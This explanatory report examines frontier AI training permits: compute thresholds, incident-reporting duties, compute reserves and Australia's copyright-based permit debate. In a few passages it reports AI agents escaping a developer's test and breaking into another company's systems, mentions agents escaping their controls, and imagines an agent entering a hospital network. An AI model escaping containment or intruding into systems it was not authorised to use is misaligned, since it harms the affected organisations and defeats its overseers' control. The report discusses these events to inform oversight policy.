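# Conditions on Frontier AI Training Permits: Incident Reporting, Public-Interest Computing and Support for Domestic Research

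## What a training permit is and what conditions can be attached to it

A training permit is a government's permission to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day (frontier training). A permit condition is a duty that a company must meet to obtain or keep the permit. Possible conditions include duties to report AI incidents to an authority, to set aside computing capacity for public-interest work, and to fund, carry out or share research in the host country. Researchers, legislators and campaigners have proposed permits for advanced AI since 2023. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia do not require training permits.

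### Training, compute and thresholds

Before training, a model is a very large set of numbers with random values. Gregory Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that it has no intelligent capability at this point. In pre-training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of data through the model, much of it text from public sources. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word or part of a word. The computers measure the error, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeat. Developers then fine-tune the model with further rounds of training on narrower material, which have traditionally taken far less computation, and release it to users.

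"Compute" can mean either processing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it. The amount is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car travels; the rate, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. A data centre that sustained 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (a one followed by eighteen zeros) would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, among the largest models of 2023, took at least that much.

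Runs of this size are practical to regulate. They cost many millions of dollars and need thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent the chips from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so another company often knows something about the run. The developer can estimate the compute before the run starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. Such runs are also rare. When the article on thresholds appeared, more than 200 models had passed 10²³ FLOP, up from two in 2017, but only the very largest had passed 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have exempted universities and small companies.

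A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order.

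Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold will over time cover models that are no longer near the frontier and miss some that are highly capable. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so more models cross any given threshold each year, including older designs and others behind the frontier. Better algorithms have also had the same effect as doubling compute roughly every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold. Improvements made after pre-training can raise performance further without counting as much toward the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* equates many of them with a fivefold increase in training compute and some with an increase of more than twentyfold.

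There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU counts everything that goes into improving the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This matters for a permit because a company has to know before it starts whether it needs one, and it may not yet know how much work it will do on the model later. It is therefore sensible to use a threshold as a filter for deciding which training runs an authority should examine, with a procedure for changing the threshold.

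### Permits, conditions and general duties

A permit system forbids an activity to everyone except those who meet its terms, as the law does with driving a car. A company must satisfy the authority before it starts, whereas under an ordinary rule it may start without approval and the authority has to find and prove any breach. Smith traces support for licensing to a fear that some harms from advanced AI could be severe, in which case legal liability would come too late because it applies only after the harm.

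Some conditions apply before the training run starts. The company might have to submit a plan for handling risks, or show that outsiders cannot steal the model from its data centre. Other conditions last as long as the permit does. Smith would make developers evaluate a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, again before release, and continuously once people are using it. Incident reporting is also a continuing duty, though an authority can require an applicant to prove beforehand that it has the staff and monitoring to notice an incident. A compute reserve, meaning a share of capacity that the permit holder must make available for public-interest work, likewise involves both kinds of condition, because the parties sign the agreement before training and the company delivers the capacity over years.

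A general duty differs from a permit condition because it applies to every company in its scope, whether or not anyone needs a permit. New York's RAISE Act, for example, includes a registration step that looks like a permit. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and the state may take action against those that fail to. Registration identifies developers to the state, but it does not require them to get approval before a training run.

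How much a permit condition adds depends on the general law. If every frontier developer must already report incidents, repeating the duty in a permit mainly adds a new sanction, the loss of permission to train. A permit condition also misses companies that train abroad and sell their models in the country, though an incident involving one of them could hurt the same people as an incident involving a company that trains there. That is a good reason to put incident reporting in general law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia's government floated incident reporting in September 2026 as an expectation on authorised training companies, then announced in November that it would legislate the duty for all frontier companies operating in the country.

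A government also has to choose which activity needs permission. It could issue one licence before development begins and attach duties that apply through to release. It could license each stage separately. Smith gives the example of Microsoft holding a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI holds one to train a model there and another to release it. Or the government could license only release, and refuse the licence if the company had trained the model carelessly. Licensing only release interferes least with research, but it does not address the risk that a foreign state steals a model halfway through training.

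### Safety permits and bargain permits

Permits for frontier training can serve two purposes. A safety permit stops training that the company has not shown to be safe enough, while a bargain permit gives the company something it wants in exchange for public benefits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a bargain in September 2026 in Australia, where copyright law effectively prevents commercial training. It asked a parliamentary inquiry for a narrow "conditional approval" and said it was open to conditions such as investment in support of Australian creators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training of AI models*. The approval would remove an obstacle that concerns authors' rights rather than whether the model is dangerous.

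Safety permits and bargain permits call for different tests. Under a safety permit, a company that cannot make its safety case may not train, however much it offers the host country. Under a bargain permit, either side can walk away, and the government gets good terms only if it controls something the company cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. A safety condition is worthwhile if it lowers risk enough to justify the burden it imposes. Judging a bargain condition means asking what the public receives, what it gives up, and whether the people who give something up (authors, for instance) are the ones who benefit.

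Incident reporting is a safety condition because it gives an authority knowledge that it can use to prevent the next failure. A compute reserve is mostly part of the bargain, because if a company gives a tenth of its data centre to hospitals and climate scientists, the training in the other nine-tenths is as risky as before. The exception is capacity that goes to safety testing, for example by an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Research obligations can fall into either group. Money for a university laboratory is a public benefit that the company pays for, while access for independent researchers who look for dangerous capabilities in the company's own model is a safety measure.

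A government can require incident reporting, public-interest computing and support for domestic research in a single permit, but a ministry that has come to rely on the free computing and research money has a reason to accept a weak safety case. Legislation could reduce this temptation by giving the safety decision to a separate body and stating that no contribution can make up for a failed safety condition.

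### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

The early proposals concerned safety. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, sets out three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Its 24 authors came from universities and policy institutes, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper makes a rather tentative case for training permits. Licensing appears only within the third block, as one option alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish breaches, and would cover releasing models and "potentially" developing them. The paper warns against both overregulation and moving too slowly, and concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute.

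In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework for advanced models. Two proposals in 2024 specified when developers would need approval. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King suggested that developers above a compute threshold give notice of development, evaluate their models and obtain a licence before release. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers in its upper compute tier to submit a safety plan and receive a permit before training or deployment.

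The campaign group ControlAI went further still. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which dates from after the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, contains three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for which applicants would present detailed plans to limit risk, including procedures for shutting a system down;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with duties to track hardware and to know who their customers are;
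- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval where they add no significant capability.

A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the compute licence would cover many sites too slow to complete a frontier run on their own in any commercially useful time. That makes some sense if the worry is that a developer will spread a run over several sites to escape notice, but it would bring in far more companies than the training licence. ControlAI would also have the regulator ban some systems outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI.

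Anderljung and colleagues, Smith, and ControlAI discuss conditions on security, evaluation, monitoring and control. Incident reporting fits among these, but a compute reserve or a duty to support local research draws on a different tradition, in which governments ask investors for something in return for access.

Later measures mostly focused on disclosure. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, which sets duties for large models but does not require a licence to train them. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

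### The position in December 2026

Several jurisdictions now place duties on frontier developers without requiring permission to train. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports has been in force since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating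 the Frontier* (2026), defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This argument is stronger against detailed permit conditions than against a short permit whose technical standards an authority can revise.

Britain has less law than any of these. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed insufficient controls on training among ten gaps. The government had by then tabled a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies (Elle Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026), but this falls some way short of a power to withhold permission.

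In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government early access to certain models. A clause in the order provides that nothing in the section creating the framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. The clause does not bind Congress, and a commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without statutory authority.

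Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public, and later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as licensing in all but name. The center opposes the administration on much else, but the libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also objects that no specific statute or set of rules binds the executive here. If they are right, the government controls the release of models, but developers may still train what they like. Their complaint nonetheless suggests that a training permit should come with published terms, stated reasons and a right to go to court.

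The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create something close to a training permit. It would halt the training of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop the models the bill covers, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains, and some individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The House and Senate versions both went to committee, and they will lapse in early January 2027 unless the present Congress passes them.

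## Who would need a permit and what the company would receive

A permit law needs a trigger, a fact about a company or its work that brings the company under the law. It must also specify who holds the permit and how long it lasts. The right choices depend on the kind of permit, because companies will try to avoid a safety permit but qualify for a bargain permit. In Australia, where copyright law obstructs commercial training, developers are asking to be covered.

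### The trigger

Most proposals use a compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in one training run. The law then has to define a run, and reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, has made that harder. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can continue this for months, including after release. Suppose it spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on reinforcement learning. Neither stage needs a permit if the law counts them separately, but if the law adds them together, the developer crosses the threshold a quarter of the way through the second stage, perhaps with an early version of the model already on sale.

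California's law on frontier models counts all the compute used on a model, which works well enough for duties that begin once the model has passed the threshold. A permit law would have to require the developer to apply before training, based on the total compute it plans to use on the model, and to return to the authority if it exceeds that amount.

Splitting the work across sites weakens the threshold further. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which copies of the model can do in separate data centres with little communication between them. Pre-training is harder to split because the chips exchange updates constantly, though some methods let each site train its own copy and combine results at intervals. A company could also pre-train in Texas and do the reinforcement learning in Queensland. If Australia counted only the operations performed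 there, the Queensland stage might fall below the threshold even though the finished model was among the most capable in the world. Counting every operation that goes into a model, across all sites and affiliates, closes this gap, but the authority then depends on the developer's records for work done abroad.

The size of the facility is easier to check, since nobody can hide how much electricity a large data centre uses, but it is a poor guide to what happens inside. According to a Treasury briefing note reported on the legal site Mondaq, Anthropic plans to secure 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Australia. On rough assumptions, that would power a million Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Together they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. A 10-megawatt site with the same chips would take about 40 days, which is still practical. A permit requirement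 limited to very large sites would miss the 10-megawatt site, and it would catch data centres that only run finished models (inference). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Anthropic will probably use its first Australian site only for inference unless copyright law changes.

A trigger based on the developer depends on the company's revenue, or on its spending on research or compute. A developer can't avoid it by splitting a training run, and everyone knows in advance which companies the law covers. New York's registration duty uses this kind of trigger, and California applies its heaviest duties to developers that pass both a revenue test and a compute threshold. A revenue test misses a laboratory that has billions from investors and nothing yet to sell, but a test based on compute spending would catch it. Company tests also don't identify which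 of a company's projects are dangerous, so for a safety permit it makes sense to use a company test to decide who must register and a compute test to decide which models need approval.

The safety duties that Australia's government announced in November would cover "frontier AI", which it describes as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. Piper Alderman notes that the government has so far given no thresholds for companies or models. The government's description will not go out of date as a FLOP figure does, but it would work poorly as the trigger for a permit because a developer cannot tell before training whether its model will be at the cutting edge.

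A high compute threshold makes little sense for a permit that offers companies legal certainty over copyright in exchange for meeting conditions. A start-up in Melbourne that copies books to train a small model faces the same law as Anthropic. If only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP qualified, the largest foreign companies would get legal certainty and local ones would not. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with the long-term future, avoids this problem in the scheme it published in June 2026. Greg Sadler, the charity's chief executive, writes in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (The Strategist, 2026) that the permit would be open to "entities conducting AI training in Australia". But a permit that broad needs a separate, higher threshold for any safety conditions, so that small start-ups don't have to maintain incident-response teams.

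### Who holds the permit, and for how long

Frontier developers often rent their data centres. In Australia, OpenAI is to be the first major customer of a NextDC site in Western Sydney. Anthropic plans to lease part of a $32 billion complex that Zerra DC, a Singaporean company, has proposed for Queensland's Western Downs. The local council had not yet approved the complex when Information Age reported the deal in September. A data centre's operator controls the land, power and water but usually cannot see what the developer is computing. The developer chooses the training data and is better placed to notice a model doing something dangerous. Conditions on energy and water should therefore apply to the operator, and incident reporting and research obligations to the developer. A compute reserve could be required of either, depending on who owns the chips.

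If the developer and the data centre operator hold separate permits, the law has to specify whether one holder's breach affects the other, such as whether the developer must stop training if the operator draws too much water. If only the developer holds a permit, it has to write the operator's duties into the lease and answer to the government for the operator's failures. Good Ancestors' scheme appears to work this way, because the company that trains the model must comply with the government's expectations for data centres whether or not it owns one.

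A permit could last for one model or for a term of years. Approving each model separately suits a safety permit, since every new model brings a new risk plan, but companies about to pay for buildings and power lines want a longer permit. According to Information Age, OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that decisions about where to train are "long-term, capital-intensive". The two approaches can be combined by giving the company a permit for, say, five years and requiring it to seek approval for each model above the compute threshold. The company would have to renew early if it changed owners, moved to a new site or suffered a serious incident.

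Protection from copyright claims has to be permanent for copying done while the permit was in force. If it ended with the permit, the company could be sued over every model trained under it, and no company would accept those terms. Refusing to renew a permit therefore stops only the next model, and the company keeps the one it has. A government that wants payments or research access for many years should attach them to the commercial use of the model, or put them in a contract that outlasts the permit.

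The government will also want to change the terms as the technology changes, and companies will want to know them before they build. Good Ancestors changed its description of its fee from "variable" to "tiered" because readers thought "variable" suggested arbitrary changes, according to the charity's emails, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom-of-information law (DISR, 2026). In The Strategist, however, Sadler counts the government's ability to keep adjusting the permit as an advantage. Fixing the terms until renewal would give companies some certainty and still let the government update the terms periodically.

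### Why copyright law keeps training out of Australia

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and training starts with copying, because the developer must download, store and process text, images or recordings. In Australia this infringes the Copyright Act 1968 unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies. The Australian Society of Authors (2025), following the Productivity Commission, points out that the law applies where the copying happens. A company that trains overseas therefore owes Australian authors nothing under Australian law, even if it took their books from pirate sites, as the society says developers did. The Act deters companies from training in Australia but does very little to stop them from using Australian books.

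Copyright law in some other countries is more accommodating to developers. Japan, Singapore and the European Union have text-and-data-mining exceptions, which let developers copy works for automated analysis without the owner's permission, though owners in the EU can opt out of commercial use. American developers rely on fair use, a general defence that the courts are still testing. The Productivity Commission raised the idea of an exception for Australia in August 2025, but the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, rejected it two months later. Mallesons' *Creators first* (2025) says the decision was meant to assure creators that developers could not use their work without permission or payment. Her department has since been consulting on paid licensing.

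According to the Treasury note, Anthropic had proposed to invest US$15 billion, which would make Australia its largest training base outside the United States. It told the government that the plan was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". It said it could negotiate with the big rights holders but not with a "long tail" of small ones, whom it would struggle to identify.

Sadler develops this point in The Strategist. No existing licence, or combination of licences, covers everything a frontier model learns from, much of which comes from outside Australia. A company could sign every available deal and still be sued by an owner it had never heard of, and a model trained only on material that is easy to license would not be competitive. Good Ancestors has also argued that paying for licences in Australia could weaken developers' legal position elsewhere. It gives no details, but the concern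 is most likely about the United States, where courts consider whether a use harms the market for a work. Buying training licences in Australia would help to prove that such a market exists. This may explain why a developer would prefer to pay a government even a large fee.

According to Mondaq, the reform options in July were a statutory licence, a collective licence and continued voluntary negotiation. Under a statutory licence, Parliament permits the use and the developer pays a fair fee. A collective licence would let a body such as the Copyright Agency negotiate for groups of owners. Either licence would pay the owners and could reach the long tail, at least for Australian works, but Good Ancestors chose a different approach.

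### The Good Ancestors scheme

The scheme has two parts, an AI training permit and a public benefit fund. A company with a permit would:

- pay a fee into consolidated revenue, the government's general account;
- let Australian rights holders opt out;
- comply with the government's expectations for data centres;
- meet "other conditions of national interest".

In return for meeting the permit's conditions, the company could train its models without copyright restrictions, and the government would help it get electricity to new sites sooner. The help with electricity is worth most to whoever builds the data centre, which may be the company's landlord.

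The permit would leave some copyright law in place. A company could not bypass paywalls or other technical protections, so publishers, including large news sites and scientific journals, could still sell access to the material behind them. Sadler says that deals like those with HarperCollins and the Associated Press are sales of this kind. An illustrator who posts her work openly to find clients, however, would have only the opt-out.

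The scheme described in Sadler's article and the emails that DISR released would give companies copyright protection in exchange for money, an opt-out and better data centres. Neither source names incident reporting, a compute reserve or a research obligation as a condition of the permit. Any of these could be added under "national interest", or under the data-centre expectations where those cover it. The emails mention energy and water commitments as examples of what the government might extract. In November 2025, Good Ancestors asked the government to include incident reporting in the National AI Plan, but as a safety measure for the whole industry.

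The fund, which would pay creators, is modelled on the Public Lending Right Act 1985, under which the government compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales lost to library lending. Good Ancestors deliberately "decoupled" the fund from the permit, so the fee would go to the Treasury and the government would separately decide which creators to pay and how much. The charity told officials that this helps with constitutional law and keeps the fund from looking like a disguised licensing scheme. The government also would not have to work out what is in each dataset before paying anyone, a problem that Sadler thinks has delayed Britain.

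Decoupling would leave creators with no claim on the fee. Sadler says they would get more than direct licensing is likely to deliver, but this can't be checked because his article gives neither a fee nor an estimate of licensing income. A later government could raise the fee and cut the fund. Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, objected to a creatives' fund on these grounds, saying it would put creators' rights "at the whim of future Governments' priorities".

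### The rights holders' objection

On 14 July 2026, 22 organisations wrote to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, asking him to reject the permit and the fund. They included the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, The Guardian, Nine and international bodies for music, film and book publishing. The *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026) calls the scheme "simply a TDM exception by another name", where TDM stands for text and data mining. Good Ancestors had argued in June that the permit is "the opposite of a TDM", because an exception is a free pass whereas a permit extracts value from the companies.

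The two sides define "exception" differently. The rights holders are right to call the permit a text-and-data-mining exception, because that term ordinarily means a rule that lets someone copy works without the owner's permission, and the permit does that. It would not be an exception if the term meant that the developer pays nothing. The opt-out does not change the ordinary meaning, since the European exception has one too, and neither does the fee, which goes to the government. According to the emails from DISR, Good Ancestors itself wrote to the government in March, before it drafted the scheme, that a deal "would require movement on a copyright training exemption". The rest of the letter is more useful for judging whether an exception with a fee is a bad idea.

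Its best argument is that some owners do not want to sell at any price, because they fear damage to a brand or because the work has cultural significance for First Nations people. An opt-out helps them only if they hear about it, act in time and can mark every copy, including those that other people have posted. Good Ancestors accepts that the opt-out must be practical for both sides, but that does not solve these problems. Much First Nations cultural knowledge also lies outside copyright, as Morrow (2026) points out in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, so no copyright opt-out would cover it.

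The letter also denies that the market has failed, since publishers and record companies are already signing licences with AI companies. Those deals do show that a developer can license large catalogues, but Anthropic's complaint was about owners with no catalogue or agent. A collective licence would address that complaint more directly than a permit would, at least within Australia. It would cover the foreign works that make up most of the training data only if foreign owners joined or the law extended the licence to them.

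The signatories also object that the permit would legitimise past infringements. That depends on how it is drafted. A permit limited to copying done after it is granted would not affect claims over earlier copying, and Parliament could specify this in one sentence.

Copyright treaties generally require a country to treat foreign authors as well as it treats its own, a principle called national treatment, and the letter argues that paying only Australians would breach it. Good Ancestors' decoupled design partly answers this, because a fund that supports culture out of general revenue is easier to reserve for citizens than a royalty is. Public lending schemes in several countries work this way. The opt-out is more open to the objection because it is part of the permit, determines whether a developer may copy a work, and is offered only to Australian rights holders. The letter also says that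 the scheme fails the "three-step test", which requires exceptions to be limited to special cases, not to conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not to unreasonably harm its owner. A permit that covers nearly all books is hard to fit within that test if training licences are becoming a normal way to exploit a book.

Polling gives the scheme less support than its sponsor suggests. *New polling shows a majority of Australians back copyright reform* (2026), published by Good Ancestors, the charity that later proposed the permit, reports a YouGov survey of 1,511 voters, taken in March and April with a preamble about data centres and copyright. In the headline finding, 61 per cent preferred a different copyright arrangement that still supported creators, and 15 per cent preferred the current law. But the question described the current law as one under which companies might train overseas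 and creators "receive little or no payment". When respondents were asked more simply whether Australia should have more flexible copyright laws to attract AI investment, alongside new measures for creators, 48 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 28 per cent did not know. Fifty-seven per cent supported a fund that AI companies would pay into directly. The June scheme has no such link between what companies pay and what creators receive, and respondents were not asked whether an author should be able to refuse.

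### The government's options and the companies' requests

Albanese answered the creators the day after the letter, saying that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to build AI without the artist's control, including over the price, and that "anything less is theft". At the same time he announced an Office of AI in his own department (PM&C). In September PM&C published *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper covering both AI training and large data centres.

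The government was also consulting in private. In September, Senator David Pocock, an independent, tabled screenshots of proposals called "AI on Australian Terms", according to Information Age. Under one option, a company that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material, including work by people it had no deal with. Under the other, a developer would sign with a collecting society or similar organisation and get access to all work in that field. A deal with the music society, for example, would cover all musicians, including non-members. Under both options, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

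Neither option is a full training permit, because access depends on private deals and the documents describe no authority that grants permission. The deals have a similar effect, though, since a company may train once it has enough of them. "Enough" would need a definition, or the largest publishers would in effect decide whether everyone else's work could be used. The collecting-society option is fairer because at least someone negotiates for non-members. Both options are hard to reconcile with what Albanese said in July, because an author who must install technical protection to keep a novel out of a training set does not control the novel's price in any ordinary sense.

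Pocock said the proposals reversed copyright protection. The opposition's legal spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, called them a text-and-data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on", and Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens accused the government of secretly appeasing technology companies. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

The two main American developers asked for different things. Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry it accepted that Australia had ruled out broad exceptions. It asked for a "narrow form of conditional approval", with possible conditions to support creators, which is close to the Good Ancestors permit. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI asked for a balanced framework under which models could learn from publicly available information, with opportunities for rights holders to collaborate. That is in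 substance a general exception, and a company that had one would need no permit and have no reason to accept conditions. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss local training until Australia had dealt with the "gating problem" of copyright. Dean Ormston, who runs the music rights body APRA AMCOS, said that investment on those terms "is not investment". He wanted training done in Australia under licence, and invited the companies to say what they needed and negotiate a price.

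### The national security case

Some of the strongest support for local training came from inside the government. Information Age also covered an inquiry hearing soon after Pocock's disclosure, where Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber-intelligence agency), said her staff already used the most advanced models but reached them only through digital connections to the United States. Hosting models in Australia would make that access more resilient. She suggested the government could require developers to give it early access to new models for testing. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, said the military could not depend on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Cameron Gifford of PM&C spoke of gaining "access and influence" over companies that trained in Australia.

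Much of this evidence supports running models in Australia rather than training them there. Crozier worries that a supplier or a foreign government could cut off a service. A copy of a finished model on Australian computers, under a contract that lets Defence keep using it, would address that risk wherever the model was trained. Training a model in Queensland without such a contract would leave the risk in place, because an American company would still own the model and remain bound by American law. It is far from clear that a data centre in Australia would have spared Australian users the American export controls of June on two Anthropic models.

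Bradshaw also complained that her agency learned about AI agents escaping their controls mostly from the media and from voluntary conversations. A reporting duty would fix that wherever the developer trains. Local training would give the government more leverage, because it could make early access a condition of permission. Engineers would also be easier to recruit if they worked in Brisbane rather than San Francisco. Helen Wilson of the industry department said that Australians had already come home from Silicon Valley to join the country's AI Safety Institute. These gains are more modest than those implied by Sadler's comparison of training to a fuel refinery and inference to a petrol station, but they are more plausible. The refinery analogy has a weakness, because the owner of a trained model can copy it to another country in hours and stop supplying the one where it was made.

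The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence accepted the argument for early access. In an October letter to Albanese, its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia be required to give the Signals Directorate early access to new models, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which cites ABC News. Of the official proposals, this comes closest to a true permit condition, because it applies to companies that train in the country and they can avoid it by training elsewhere.

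### The committee's report and recommendation 25

The committee published its final report, "Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way", in November. It supports frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) covers the report's 46 recommendations in more detail. Recommendation 25 proposes a licensing framework to enforce national standards for AI infrastructure, such as large data centres. The standards would cover power, water and location, and existing state, territory and local planning processes would keep a role. The committee wants data centres to bring their own power, and it seeks benefits such as local jobs and training from both the companies that build the sites and their tenants. It also suggests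 that the government consider set-aside capacity for public-interest work.

This licence applies to the data centre. A data centre that only runs inference would need one, and a developer could train a frontier model in Australia without one as long as its landlord held it. The licence suits requirements on power and water, but it is the wrong instrument for duties that concern the model. The committee instead directs its recommendations on risk monitoring, independent evaluation and incident reporting at the frontier developers themselves, and suggests that those training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

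The report leaves open who would need the infrastructure licence, who would issue it and how it would fit with planning approval. Who holds the licence matters most for the benefits expected of tenants. If only the operator needs one, the government can impose obligations on Anthropic or OpenAI only through their leases. If the tenant needs one as well, the licence starts to resemble a training permit, and the government will have to decide whether it covers all large customers or only those that train models. Who issues the licence matters because a site such as the one in the Western Downs already needs the council's approval. A federal licence could duplicate or contradict the local decision unless the law gives each body separate questions to decide.

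On copyright, the committee tries to satisfy both sides but leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a company may train on a work if negotiations with its owner fail. It says that creators must keep control of their work, that AI companies "must pay for that Australian content first", and that a company training in Australia should have to negotiate a commercial deal wherever the owner is clearly identifiable and accessible. It also wants developers to account for their training data, perhaps through summaries or auditable records, but it does not expressly recommend that they obtain owners' permission. If a company may train without a deal, the owner has a right to be paid but no right to refuse. If it may not, the owner has a veto, and the company lacks the certainty that the committee also wants to give it. Any permit or statutory licence that Australia adopts will have to settle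 this. The government's November announcement on frontier AI did not cover copyright.

APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the finding that creators must keep control. Pocock, who dissented from the committee's report, would make AI companies responsible for seeking permission, reject any opt-out, and leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce existing protections. There is a case for waiting, since American courts may clarify fair use in that time and the market for licences may mature. Enforcement is the weaker half of his plan, because Australian law does not cover copying done overseas, where the companies now train.

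## Which incidents would have to be reported

A reporting duty covers only events that meet the law's definition of an incident. California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from one of its tests and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the law did not require a report. Australia's government, which plans to legislate a reporting duty for frontier companies, will also have to decide how to define a reportable incident, as will any government that puts the duty in a training permit.

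### The parts of a definition

A definition of a reportable incident has to specify the kinds of event it covers, such as the theft of a model, a cyberattack by one, or the failure of a safeguard, and a threshold for harm. A law can cover only events that caused a death or damage above a certain sum, or it can also cover events that only revealed an increased risk of such harm.

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, along with events that hurt someone, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Near misses are worth reporting because the same safeguard failed whether or not harm followed. If an agent gets into a hospital's network and happens to stop there, the hospital and the developer have as much to fix as if it had switched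 off equipment. However, a definition that included everything that could have caused serious harm would cover a large share of everyday errors, since even one wrong dosage from a chatbot could have killed a patient.

The causal link matters because people usually do the harm with the model's help. For example, a criminal might rob a bank using a program that a model partly wrote. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, and it excludes information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The EU's AI Act covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", a test that is broader and harder to apply.

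A definition can also be limited to one stage of a model's life: training, testing, internal use by the developer, or release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory only after deployment, even though it classes frontier AI development, like civil nuclear power and aviation, as critical to national security. Under that limit, a training permit would produce no reports about a model until it had been trained and deployed.

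### California, New York and the European Union

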